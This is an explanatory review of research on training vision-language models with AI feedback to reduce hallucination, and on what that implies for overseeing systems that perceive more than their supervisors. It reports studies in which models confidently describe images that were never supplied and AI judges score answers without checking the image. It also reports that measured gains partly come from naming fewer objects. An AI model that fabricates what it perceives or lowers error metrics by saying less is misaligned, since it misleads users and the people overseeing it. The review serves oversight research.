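# What AI feedback on images implies for supervising models that perceive more than people do

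## The question and the terms it needs

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about footage. These models are known to hallucinate, which means they make statements about an image that the image does not support, such as mentioning a dog when describing an empty street. Researchers have reduced hallucination by training models on the judgments of other AI models, and sometimes on a model's judgments of its own answers. Those results bear on the harder problem of supervising systems that perceive things their supervisors cannot. Some such systems already exist, and it is unclear whether the same kind of training could keep them truthful.

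If a model says that the clock in a photograph reads around 11:20, anyone who can tell the time can check this by looking at the photograph. But if a system flags an abdominal CT scan for early pancreatic cancer when the scan looks normal, a supervisor learns little about whether the system is right by looking at the scan again. Mayo Clinic researchers ran a system of this sort on nearly 2,000 scans that had all initially been read as normal, and it picked out 73% of the cancers that were later diagnosed. The system works from numerical features of the scan and is not a vision-language model, but its supervisor faces the same problem.

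The clock claim is checkable by looking, meaning that the supervisor can tell whether it is true from the same image the model saw. The cancer claim is not checkable by looking, and the researchers could score it only because they knew which patients later received a diagnosis. Such a diagnosis is an outcome label, a label that comes from a record, a later event or another instrument rather than from a person's reading of the image.

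### How preference training works

A developer gives a model an image and a question and has it write two answers. A judge picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these comparisons makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer the judge prefers. When the judges are people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI feedback uses an AI model as the judge instead. The labeler is the model that supplies the judgments, and the student is the model that learns from them. The labeler can be a larger model, a comparable model, or the student itself.

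The older way to turn judgments into training has two stages. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the judge's choices, then trains the student to earn high predicted rewards. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and reads the reward off the difference between the two:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

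Here *x* is the image and the question, *y* is an answer, π_θ is the probability the student now gives that answer, and π_ref is the probability the frozen copy gives it. The constant β controls how far the student may drift from the copy. An answer whose probability has not changed has a reward of zero. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a prominent experiment with AI feedback on images, set β to 0.1. At that value, an answer that has become twice as likely has a reward of about 0.07, and one that has become half as likely has a reward of about −0.07. For each pair, training raises the reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs in which the rejected answer still has the higher reward.

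The formula has no term for truth. It distinguishes the two answers only by which one the judge chose, so if the judge prefers a fluent falsehood, training makes the student more likely to produce it. How much preference training can improve truthfulness therefore depends on how well the judge can tell true answers from false ones and on what the student already knows.

A long answer is hard to judge as a whole, because a description of a kitchen, for example, may contain nine true statements and one false one. A labeler can instead judge atomic claims, which are single statements that can be true or false by themselves. For example, a labeler can turn the atomic claim "The clock reads around 11:20" into a yes-or-no question about the picture.

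### Supervisors who see less

A weak supervisor is a person or model less capable at the task than the system it trains or judges. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that people will be weak supervisors of superhuman models, such as one that writes a million lines of code too complicated for anyone to vet. No such model was available to study, so they had small models label data for large ones. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the large model outperforms the small model that labeled its data, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on true labels but 70% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, then weak supervision has recovered half the gap.

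Scalable oversight instead tries to improve the supervisor's judgment, for instance by having models criticize each other's work in front of a person. Experimenters can study this with images by deliberately handicapping the supervisor. They use a blind judge, who must decide a question about an image after seeing only a small part of it or none at all.

With images, "more capable than the supervisor" can mean several things. Superhuman perception means extracting true information from an image or other sensor reading when people cannot extract that information from it. People may be unable to do so for at least three reasons.

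A model can perceive more than people do by having more time and patience. For example, it might count every car in a year of traffic footage. This ability is superhuman only in practice, because no person would do the whole count but any person could check any given minute of it. A supervisor can check a random sample and use it to estimate the error rate for the rest. The sample will tend to miss rare errors, but the supervisor can see well enough to judge the footage in it.

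The pancreatic scans contain signals that people do not see, and more time to look helps much less here. The distinction between seen and unseen signals is not sharp, though, because radiologists caught a fair share of these cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer* reports that radiologists in the same study detected 39% of the cancers and the system detected 73%. For cancers more than two years from diagnosis, the rates were 23% and 68%.

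Other systems use sensors that people lack, such as radar, sonar or thermal cameras. People see only a picture that software has drawn from the readings, and that picture may leave out what the model used. Supervision can still be easier here than with the scan, because people can sometimes check the model's conclusion directly. If a model infers from radar that a ship is under the clouds, an aircraft can fly out and look.

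Within each of these categories, some claims report what is visible in an image and others report what follows from it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a practical test for telling them apart in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of 522 questions about what scenes imply. If a sharp close-up of the right region makes the answer obvious, they treat the question as one about perception and discard it. They keep questions such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone in a video stops running after a bus.

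People can check a claim about the clock by looking, but for an inferred claim they have to rely on agreement, which they can often reach. Guo and colleagues admitted a question only if independent reviewers agreed unanimously on the answer. About 15% of the questions first written survived the full review, though many failed for reasons other than disagreement, mainly because they tested plain perception. Agreement is also a weaker standard than a clock face, since the runner may have had a reason that no viewer guessed. When a model draws an inference that people would not, the supervisor cannot check it against either the picture or a consensus. The cancer claim is an example, because the disease is inferred from a signal in the pixels and radiologists mostly do not make that inference.

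### How well current models see

One might expect that models good enough to raise this worry already see as well as people do. On some tasks they do. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six leading general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks and set the scores beside human scores that the benchmarks' makers had published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest overall. A selection of its results:

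| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Medical understanding | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

In the last two rows, the model far outscores the human reference on questions about medical images, where book knowledge helps, but falls far below it when it has to tell one type of cell nucleus from another. Rasheed and colleagues observe that the models can often find and outline the nuclei but then misclassify them. A supervisor who judged such a model by how well it discusses medicine would overestimate how well it sees.

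People are also much better than models at working out what a scene implies. In the test by Guo and colleagues, twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6%. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' failures to not perceiving something in plain view, 41% to not inferring something unseen, and only 5% to errors of logic.

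Scores like these depend heavily on which questions the testers keep. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three tries at each of 2,876 questions about things in plain view, and it got 65.6% right at least once. On counting it got 27.5%, compared with 82.7% in the table above. Su and colleagues kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models had mastered. Their figures show that models still miss many easy things, but they don't estimate how often a model errs on an ordinary photograph.

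AI models are known to be poor at reading analog clocks. When ClockBench, a test of this skill, first appeared in 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and five people averaged 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%. Newer models may well do better, but an AI labeler from that period could not reliably check a claim about what a clock shows, even though anyone can.

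### Three readings of the results with AI feedback

On the most hopeful reading, AI feedback is a general way to supervise systems stronger than their supervisors. Yu and colleagues call it "a promising way to guide super-intelligent models", but this is a passing remark about AI feedback in general, and their experiments do not test it. The labeler need not be better than the student, since a student can improve on feedback from a peer or from itself. Burns and colleagues suggest why a worse labeler might also work. A strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the supervisor only has to draw it out, and flawed labels may be enough for that. In their language tasks, training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. There is also a real need for such a method. Lin (2026), in *Scalable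 Oversight Across Generative Visual AI*, writes that vision-language models "match or surpass most humans at the skills being judged". That is a more generous view than the benchmarks above support, but Lin is referring to the evaluation of generated images and video.

Burns and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. Their strong models had learned from text in which people displayed the skills being tested, which may have made those skills unusually easy to draw out. A model's knowledge of signs of disease that no one has seen, and so no one has described, could be much harder to draw out.

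A more deflationary reading is that the training works because claims about images are easy to check. Burns and colleagues note that scalable oversight methods usually exploit some helpful structure in the problem, such as being able to break it into parts or to judge an answer more easily than produce one. Image descriptions can be broken into atomic claims, and the labeler can check each claim against the picture. Yu and colleagues found that people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs when the labeler went claim by claim, but with only 66.7% when it scored whole answers. On this reading, the training should work less well as claims become harder to check by looking. "This scan shows early cancer" is already an atomic claim, so breaking up the radiology report doesn't make it easier to check. Even the agreement figures depend on human evaluators being able to look at the pictures and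 judge the labels themselves.

One can also doubt that AI labelers check image claims well. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked four commercial models which way eye-chart symbols pointed. One of them, Gemini in its fast mode, was 96% consistent with itself but only 43% accurate. A labeler like that would produce data that looked clean but was full of errors, which the student model would learn. Comparing several labelers may help, because in the same study an estimate of quality based only on the models' consensus, without an answer key, tracked true accuracy almost perfectly. But Guo and colleagues found that when five or more models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, and labelers that overlook the same cue will not correct one another.

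The training could have worked even if this doubt is justified, because a labeler that errs often can still be right often enough, over thousands of pairs, to make a student more truthful on average. The doubt is also compatible with the view that image claims are easy to check, if "easy" means easy for a person. The clock is easy for a person, but GPT-5.4 got it wrong half the time.

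## Training experiments: what AI feedback on images achieved

Before RLAIF-V, researchers who wanted AI feedback on images mostly got it from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V was far stronger than the student models it judged, so they might have improved only by acquiring some of its ability. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues tested whether a labeler closer to the student's own level would work. In one experiment, LLaVA-NeXT, a model with 34 billion parameters, judged answers from LLaVA 1.5, an open model with 7 billion. In the other, a 12-billion-parameter model called OmniLMM judged its own answers.

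### One answer through the procedure

Suppose the student is asked to describe a photograph of a town square. It writes several descriptions, changing only the random seed between them. This keeps their style alike, so that the student later learns from differences in content. One description might read: "The clock on the tower reads around 11:20. Two people are sitting on a bench, and a dog is lying at their feet. It is a peaceful scene."

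A small language model splits this into atomic claims, leaving out the remark about peace because it is an opinion, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. The labeler gets the photograph with one question at a time, and the software records the labeler's probabilities for "yes" and "no". If the labeler puts 70% on no and 20% on yes for "Is a dog lying at their feet?", the claim is rejected. If it puts 60% on yes and 30% on no for "Does the clock read around 11:20?", the claim passes, even if the labeler has mixed up the hour and minute hands and the clock really shows 3:55.

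A description's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so this one scores −1. Suppose a second description gives the same time, leaves out the dog and mentions a bicycle that the labeler accepts. It scores 0, so it is the preferred answer when the two are paired. This pair trains the student to stop mentioning the dog but not to change its reading of the clock, because both descriptions contain the same reading. The score also ignores the labeler's confidence, so a claim rejected at 51% counts as much as one rejected at 99%.

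The procedure then keeps at most two pairs per instruction. It also drops pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. Without this second filter, the student could learn to avoid errors by writing less. Direct preference optimization then trains the student on the remaining pairs, the updated student writes new descriptions, and the labeler judges those. Yu and colleagues ran four such rounds with 4,000 instructions each. For each student, collecting the feedback took about two days and training took six to eight hours, on one machine with eight GPUs.

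### What the training changed

The main measure was Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for common objects that are not in the picture and reports the share of responses with at least one such object. For MHumanEval, people looked for hallucinations of any kind in answers to 146 prompts. The part of AMBER used here consists of yes-or-no questions about images, and MMStar is a multiple-choice test of general ability. All figures are percentages.

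| Model | Responses with false objects | Responses with any hallucination | AMBER accuracy | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, before | 54.5 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, after | 10.5 | 44.5 | 76.8 | 35.4 |
| Its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6 | 53.4 | 81.4 | 51.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, before | 19.4 | 52.7 | 86.5 | 39.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B, after judging itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 88.0 | 40.9 |
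| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 83.4 | 50.4 |

The 7B student described fewer nonexistent objects than its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT, but it was not a better model overall. It trailed the labeler by 16 points on MMStar and also trailed on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, which resemble the labeler's task during training. The likely explanation is that LLaVA-NeXT, when asked, can spot many errors that it makes itself when writing freely, so a student trained on its answers can write more carefully than it does.

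The result for OmniLMM is more surprising, because no stronger model judged its answers. Llama 3 70B, a larger text-only model, had a small part in the preparation, supplying the examples from which the splitting model learned to extract claims. It never received the images, so OmniLMM made every judgment about what they contained. Training therefore taught OmniLMM to use in its descriptions what it could already tell, at least some of the time, when asked directly.

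The fall from 19.4% to 4.5% covers only hallucinated common objects, the easiest errors to count. When people looked for any kind of hallucination, they still found one in 35.6% of the trained model's responses. Yu and colleagues describe common-object hallucination as mostly eliminated, and they built another benchmark, RefoMB, to cover more. Its 360 instructions on 120 images include reading text and inferring relationships between people. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction, using a written description of the image, about 700 words long, that people had corrected and checked. Yu and colleagues used descriptions because they did not trust GPT-4V to judge answers by looking at the images itself.

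On the 261 test questions of RefoMB, the 7B student's trustworthiness win rate rose from 36.8% to 44.4%, and the 12B model's rose from 45.4% to 54.8%. The gains varied with the kind of question. The 7B student improved on perception but fell from 42.2% to 35.9% on inferring attributes such as a person's identity or an object's function. The 12B model improved on inferring attributes, and rose from 35.5% to 56.6% on relationships. Each of these reasoning categories has fewer than 40 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise. Still, the improvement seems to extend beyond a list of common objects to some things that viewers must infer, though a person could determine all of them from a good description of the picture.

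After training, the model can also judge its own answers. The formula for direct preference optimization gives every answer a reward, and Yu and colleagues had the 7B model write 32 answers and keep the one with the highest reward per word-piece. The share of responses with false objects fell further, from 10.5% to 6.8%. For the 12B model, choosing among 16 answers left that share at 4.5% but reduced the share of responses with any hallucination from 35.6% to 29.5%. The 12B model's reward also helped choose better answers from two other models, LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat.

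### Which parts of the procedure did the work

Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in smaller training runs, all with the 7B student. They also had people check whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the rejected one. The table also includes the untrained student for reference.

| Feedback | Human agreement with the pairs | Responses with false objects |
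|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% |
| 34B labeler, scoring whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V ratings (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| 12B labeler, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| 34B labeler, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |

The row for whole answers is the most informative. The labeler was the same 34B model with the same access to the images, but training on its overall scores achieved almost nothing, and accuracy on AMBER stayed at 73.5%. This is good evidence for the deflationary reading, on which the method works because image descriptions break into easy pieces. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for whole answers asked about helpfulness as well as truth, which may explain some of the disagreement.

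The agreement figures deserve some caution. Ties count as agreement, so a judge choosing at random would score above 50%. The sample may also have been small, since 29, 27 and 20 pairs out of 30 would give the reported 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7%. The differences in the trained students follow the same pattern, though, and don't depend on that sample.

The way claims are combined into a score also matters. When Yu and colleagues scored answers by the proportion of rejected claims rather than their number, human agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the trained student mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 27.1% of responses rather than 13.3%. However, counting only rejected claims doesn't penalize answers for leaving out true statements.

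The GPT-4V ratings in the table come from *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that follows the older approach of using the strongest available judge. It contains 82,400 instructions, each answered by at least four models from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. This cost about $0.004 per instruction, roughly a forty-fifth of what human annotation had cost in an earlier project. People agreed with GPT-4V's preferences in 76% of 200 comparisons, which was also how often they agreed with each other. That is lower than the 92.3% above, probably in part because Yu and colleagues accepted ties.

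Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these preferences and called the result Silkie. It improved on every benchmark they tried, but only modestly on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination (from 2.89 to 3.02). Training on GPT-4V's ratings raised the model's score on a perception test from 1,439 to 1,540, whereas always counting GPT-4V's own answer as the best lowered it to 1,210. So the ratings carried information that a blanket preference for GPT-4V's answers did not. When Yu and colleagues tested Silkie, 27.1% of its responses mentioned objects that weren't in the image, compared with 40.4% for the original Qwen-VL-Chat.

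In the table, people agreed with GPT-4V's pairs slightly more often than with the 12B labeler's, but the 12B labeler produced the better student. A likely reason is that VLFeedback's answers came from many models, whereas RLAIF-V uses the student's own. Yu and colleagues tested this with RLHF-V, their earlier dataset in which people had marked and corrected hallucinations in models' answers. The 7B student mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 28.5% of responses when trained on these human corrections, compared with 10.1% when trained with the RLAIF-V procedure on the same instructions.

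A fair comparison between human and AI judges would need people to judge the student's own samples, and none of these runs did that. The results therefore don't show that the AI labeler judged images better than people did. None of the answers that people corrected in RLHF-V came from the student, LLaVA 1.5 7B. About two thirds came from two other models, whose patterns of error on MMHal-Bench were unrelated to LLaVA 1.5's, so the corrections mostly addressed mistakes that this student did not make. In a further run, Yu and colleagues kept the AI procedure but used the human-written answers as the preferred ones. These were more accurate than the student's own best samples, yet the rate of false objects went back up to 25.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the student learned superficial differences in wording instead of facts.

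### Fewer false objects, and fewer true ones

A model can lower its rate of false objects by mentioning fewer objects. The length filter in RLAIF-V guards against short answers, but long answers can also mention few objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) re-tested RLAIF-V's published 7B model to see how much of its improvement came from mentioning fewer objects.

Lee had the model describe 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection in which every image comes with a list of the objects it contains. False mentions fell from 14.4% of all object mentions to 3.4%, but the share of real objects that the descriptions included also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%. The average description grew from 90 words to 93 after training, but the number of different kinds of object it named fell from 3.2 to 2.2. Lee's error rates imply that each description lost about 0.7 false objects and 0.3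 or 0.4 true ones, or about two false objects for every true one. That is much better than leaving out objects at random, but the fall from 54.5% to 10.5% does not reflect the loss of true objects.

To separate the two effects, Lee made the untrained model end its descriptions earlier, so that they covered only as many real objects as the trained model's. Stopping early, which requires no training or judge, reproduced 61% of the improvement, and 58% on a second set of 500 COCO photographs. At equal coverage, the trained model's rate of false mentions was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower.

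That remaining advantage looks real. RLAIF-V kept more of its improvement than the other three preference-trained versions of LLaVA 1.5 in the study, including one trained with a reward based on the hallucination metric itself. It was also the only one whose preference for real objects over false ones depended strongly on the image. On AMBER's images, where the trained model covered almost as many objects as before, early stopping reproduced only 20% of the gain. Lee studied only versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B, with a single prompt, so the findings may not carry over to the 12B model that judged itself.

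Lee made the trained model write more to test whether it missed objects only because it stopped too soon. The model mostly repeated objects it had already named, and it recovered only 2% of the lost coverage. The untrained model, describing the same pictures, named about half of the objects that the trained one missed.

Answers to direct questions shifted in a similar way. On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, the trained 7B model was 3.4 to 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the untrained one. Lee could reproduce this drop almost exactly by making the untrained model less likely to answer yes. The 12B model has a milder form of the same weakness. *FINER* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about fine details that are not in the image, reports strong gains for the 12B model on open-ended answers, but on four benchmarks made mainly of yes-or-no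 questions, including POPE, it scored 0.3 to 2.7 points below the untrained OmniLMM. The effect depends on the test, since Yu and colleagues had reported gains for both trained models on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. Still, the results together suggest that the training changed what the models assert more than it improved their perception.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025), the technical report of a small open model, describes RLAIF-V as one stage of that model's training. This stage follows the steps above and extends them to video, where hallucination is especially common. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new training rule on the original RLAIF-V and RLHF-V datasets, with LLaVA 1.5 still among the student models. Much of this literature builds on LLaVA 1.5, which dates from 2023, so its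 results provide little evidence of how today's strongest models would respond to the same training.

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after three rounds of training, LLaVA 1.5 13B mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 5.4% of its responses, down from 44.8%. The 7B version's rate fell from 49.0% to 27.6%.

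The researchers began by testing whether a model can catch its own errors. They had LLaVA 1.5 7B describe 500 images, and for every false object in a description they asked the same model whether that object was in the image. If it answered no, they deleted the object. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and false mentions fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all mentions. The model therefore answered no for somewhat more than a third of its false objects. The test covered only false objects, so a model that answered no to everything would have received a perfect score. LLaVA 1.5 doesn't do that, since it scores about 86 out of 100 on POPE, which also asks about objects that are present. But it said that more than half of its false objects were in the image, and self-checking cannot remove those.

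During training, Chen and colleagues rewarded each sentence according to the model's own judgment that it mentioned nothing absent from the image. They added a second reward for the quality of the complete description, which the model could earn only if every object it named was on the dataset's list for that image. That list is an answer key, which people had drawn up by looking at the pictures. The two parts contributed as follows in a single round with the 7B model:

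| Training signal | Responses with false objects |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% |
| Model's own check | 46.7% |
| Model's own check, with a search over possible continuations | 45.6% |
| Second reward with the answer key, with search | 44.0% |
| Both rewards, with search | 32.0% |

Without the answer key, the model's own check and the search together lowered the rate by only 3.4 points. The fall to 5.4% is therefore weak evidence that a model can supervise itself, and RLAIF-V 12B remains the better example. The two results aren't precisely comparable, because measurements of the same untrained model vary from study to study. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, Yu and colleagues report false objects in 54.5% of responses, Chen and colleagues 49.0%, and *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) 46.3%.

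Chen and colleagues also found that supervision from a model that sees more than the student can be harmful. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B to imitate image descriptions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On AMBER, the share of the student's responses containing hallucinations doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%. They argue that the stronger model mentions small details that the student cannot make out, so the student learns to guess. Some of the increase probably reflects longer descriptions, because the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose much less, from 7.6% to 9.2%. Chen and colleagues take the result as an argument against feedback from stronger models in general, which seems too broad. In RLAIF-V, LLaVA-NeXT was also stronger than its student, but it only chose between answers the student had written, so the student was not trained to give details that only LLaVA-NeXT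 could see.

*Beyond Seeing* (2026) warns that an answer rewritten to serve as the preferred one in a training pair can keep the original hallucination or add another. The study had outside AI judges check an existing set of such pairs and repair the bad ones before training. Even so, none of the trained models with a valid POPE score beat the untrained model.

These newer results add detail without changing the basic finding of RLAIF-V. Models still learn to make fewer false statements about things that people can see, and researchers still measure this against lists and descriptions that people made by looking at the images. Of the newer results, Lee's re-test most changes how to interpret the original numbers, making them less impressive.

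### Whether a labeler was ever weaker than its student

The most useful experiment on supervising superhuman perception would use a labeler that sees less well than the student, but none of the runs described so far did. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues used either a much stronger model or the student itself as the labeler. The "smaller labeler" in their comparison, OmniLMM 12B, was smaller than LLaVA-NeXT but still much stronger than the 7B student it judged. GPT-4V, the labeler for VLFeedback, was stronger than every other model in the pool. Chen and colleagues combined self-judgment with an answer key.

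Yu and colleagues reused the feedback from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models. This reduced hallucination in those models too, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. One of the four, LLaVA 1.5 13B, is slightly larger than OmniLMM, but it is older and more error-prone, so this was not a useful example of a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

The other is the main run with the 7B student. By the end, that student mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image than LLaVA-NeXT did, so in the last rounds its labeler may have been worse than it was at describing images. But during training LLaVA-NeXT only answered yes-or-no questions, and it was still better at those, scoring 81.4% on AMBER to the student's 76.8%.

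The preference for strong labelers is common in this field. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which trains a model to check whether captions match images, describes judgments from stronger vision-language models as a common source of training data for such checkers. The paper instead has the checker learn from itself.

Researchers have tried weaker labelers with text. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used a language model with 125 million parameters to label preferences for students up to a hundred times larger, with 13 billion. The students did about as well as those trained on human feedback, and sometimes better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the weak model first learns from a set of human preferences, for example 34,000, and then labels the remaining data. These results are encouraging, but they concern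 which of two replies people would prefer, and a small model can learn a good deal about that from examples. Examples seem less likely to help a labeler judge whether a photograph contains a dog if it cannot make out the dog.

### What the method needed from the task

RLAIF-V worked because certain features of describing photographs make a labeler of modest ability good enough. Each of these features could be missing when a system perceives more than its supervisor.

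The labeler could reject the dog because it had the same photograph as the student. A supervisor of the pancreatic cancer system has the same scan as the system, but the scan helps only if the supervisor can find the answer in it.

The answers could also be split into claims that the labeler could judge one at a time. The comparison with whole-answer scores suggests that this was nearly essential, at least for a labeler of that quality. Most of what a photograph shows can be split this way, because whether there is a dog does not depend on the time on a clock. A judgment that rests on many faint signs at once may be impossible to split, or it may split into signs that are weak evidence on their own.

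Answering yes-or-no questions about an image was easier for the models than describing it. This gap allowed OmniLMM to improve without help, and Chen and colleagues measured it directly in LLaVA 1.5. A model writing freely tends to add things that usually appear in that kind of scene, such as a clock on a living-room wall, while a specific question directs it back to the image. The cancer scan has no such gap, because the yes-or-no question is the whole task.

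Finally, the student could already write a better answer some of the time. Both answers in a pair came from the student, so training could only increase the frequency of answers it could already produce. If every sample contained the same mistake, as with the clock above, no pair would correct it. A very capable system would meet this condition more easily, since its samples may well include the right answer, but the labeler would still have to recognize it.

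## Diagnostic tests: whether AI judges look at the image

RLAIF-V depends on the labeler checking each claim against the picture, but a labeler can also judge a claim by how likely it sounds. It could say there is a clock on a living-room wall because living rooms often have one, and for many photographs it would be right. The training results don't show which method the labeler used, so researchers have tested AI judges directly.

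### How often judges choose the wrong answer

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *VL-RewardBench* that an earlier benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, had found substantial agreement between AI judges and people when the judges compared two answers. They wanted a harder test, so they assembled 1,250 pairs of answers and had people confirm which answer in each pair was better. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, chose correctly in about two thirds of the pairs. Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, chose correctly in 39.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

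These error rates don't apply to ordinary labeling, because for about three quarters of the benchmark the researchers kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged. Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time on pairs drawn at random.

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that judges err mainly in seeing what is in the image. The average error rate was 41.8% on reasoning pairs but above 67% on pairs about whether an object is present or what it is. But this comparison is unfair because the reasoning pairs had not gone through the filter. The difference also mostly disappears for the best judges. GPT-4o got 67.6% of the hallucination pairs and 70.5% of the reasoning pairs right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 72.5% and 64.2%.

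A differently built benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), produced different results. It tested judges on 5,211 pairs labeled by experts. The best judges scored 72%, and most models had particular trouble with reasoning and safety. On *MMRB2*, which *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) calls the current standard, newer frontier judges reportedly still score 10 to 25 points below human agreement.

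### Failing to see, and failing to use what was seen

A judge that accepts a false description may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly but followed the description anyway. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these cases. They changed one visual detail in correct answers, such as a color or a count, and left the reasoning intact. The judge had to prefer the original answer to the altered one. They also asked the judge a plain question about the same detail.

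Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs, it misjudged the answers and also got the plain question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In another 16.4%, it misjudged the answers despite getting the plain question right. A model of similar size that other researchers had trained specifically for judging made fewer errors (23.5%), but in well over half of those cases it had answered the plain question correctly. Both judges did much better when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, which suggests that they relied on the quality of the argument to spot bad answers.

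Training on examples of this kind reduced the specialized judge's errors to 14.3%. So the weakness can be at least partly fixed if someone can supply answers known to be correct.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran a broader test on 26 models. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers replaced the image or the question. A judge that uses the image should lower its score sharply when the new image is black or unrelated. The table gives the average fall as a share of the largest fall possible, so a drop from 9 to 5 counts as 50%.

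| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% | 99% |
| Average, all judges | 29% | 52% | 98% |

Almost every judge detected answers that didn't fit the question, but many failed to detect answers that didn't fit the image. The unrelated-image results seem more telling than the black-image results. A judge might have good reason not to score an answer when the image is black, although the overall results changed little when Lee, Park and Im let three judges decline. But an unrelated image plainly doesn't match the answer. At GPT-5.1's average score reduction, an answer that earned a 9 with the original image would still get about 6.6 with an unrelated one.

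Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 passed the mismatch test easily, so ignoring the image is not a fixed limitation of AI judges. But GPT-5.1 was also a leading model when it came out, so a developer choosing a labeler by general ability could have picked one that ignores the image.

### Questions that models answer without the image

Another test is to remove the image and check whether the model still describes one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to leading models with no image attached and no warning that it was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number for a Texas license plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5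 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

When told to base their statements on the visual evidence, models described missing images even more often, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat interfaces did better than the bare models, at least when the prompt didn't mention an attachment.

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since most of the questions are multiple-choice, but not all of it. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 61.5% with them, whereas random guessing would get 20%. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions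 from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

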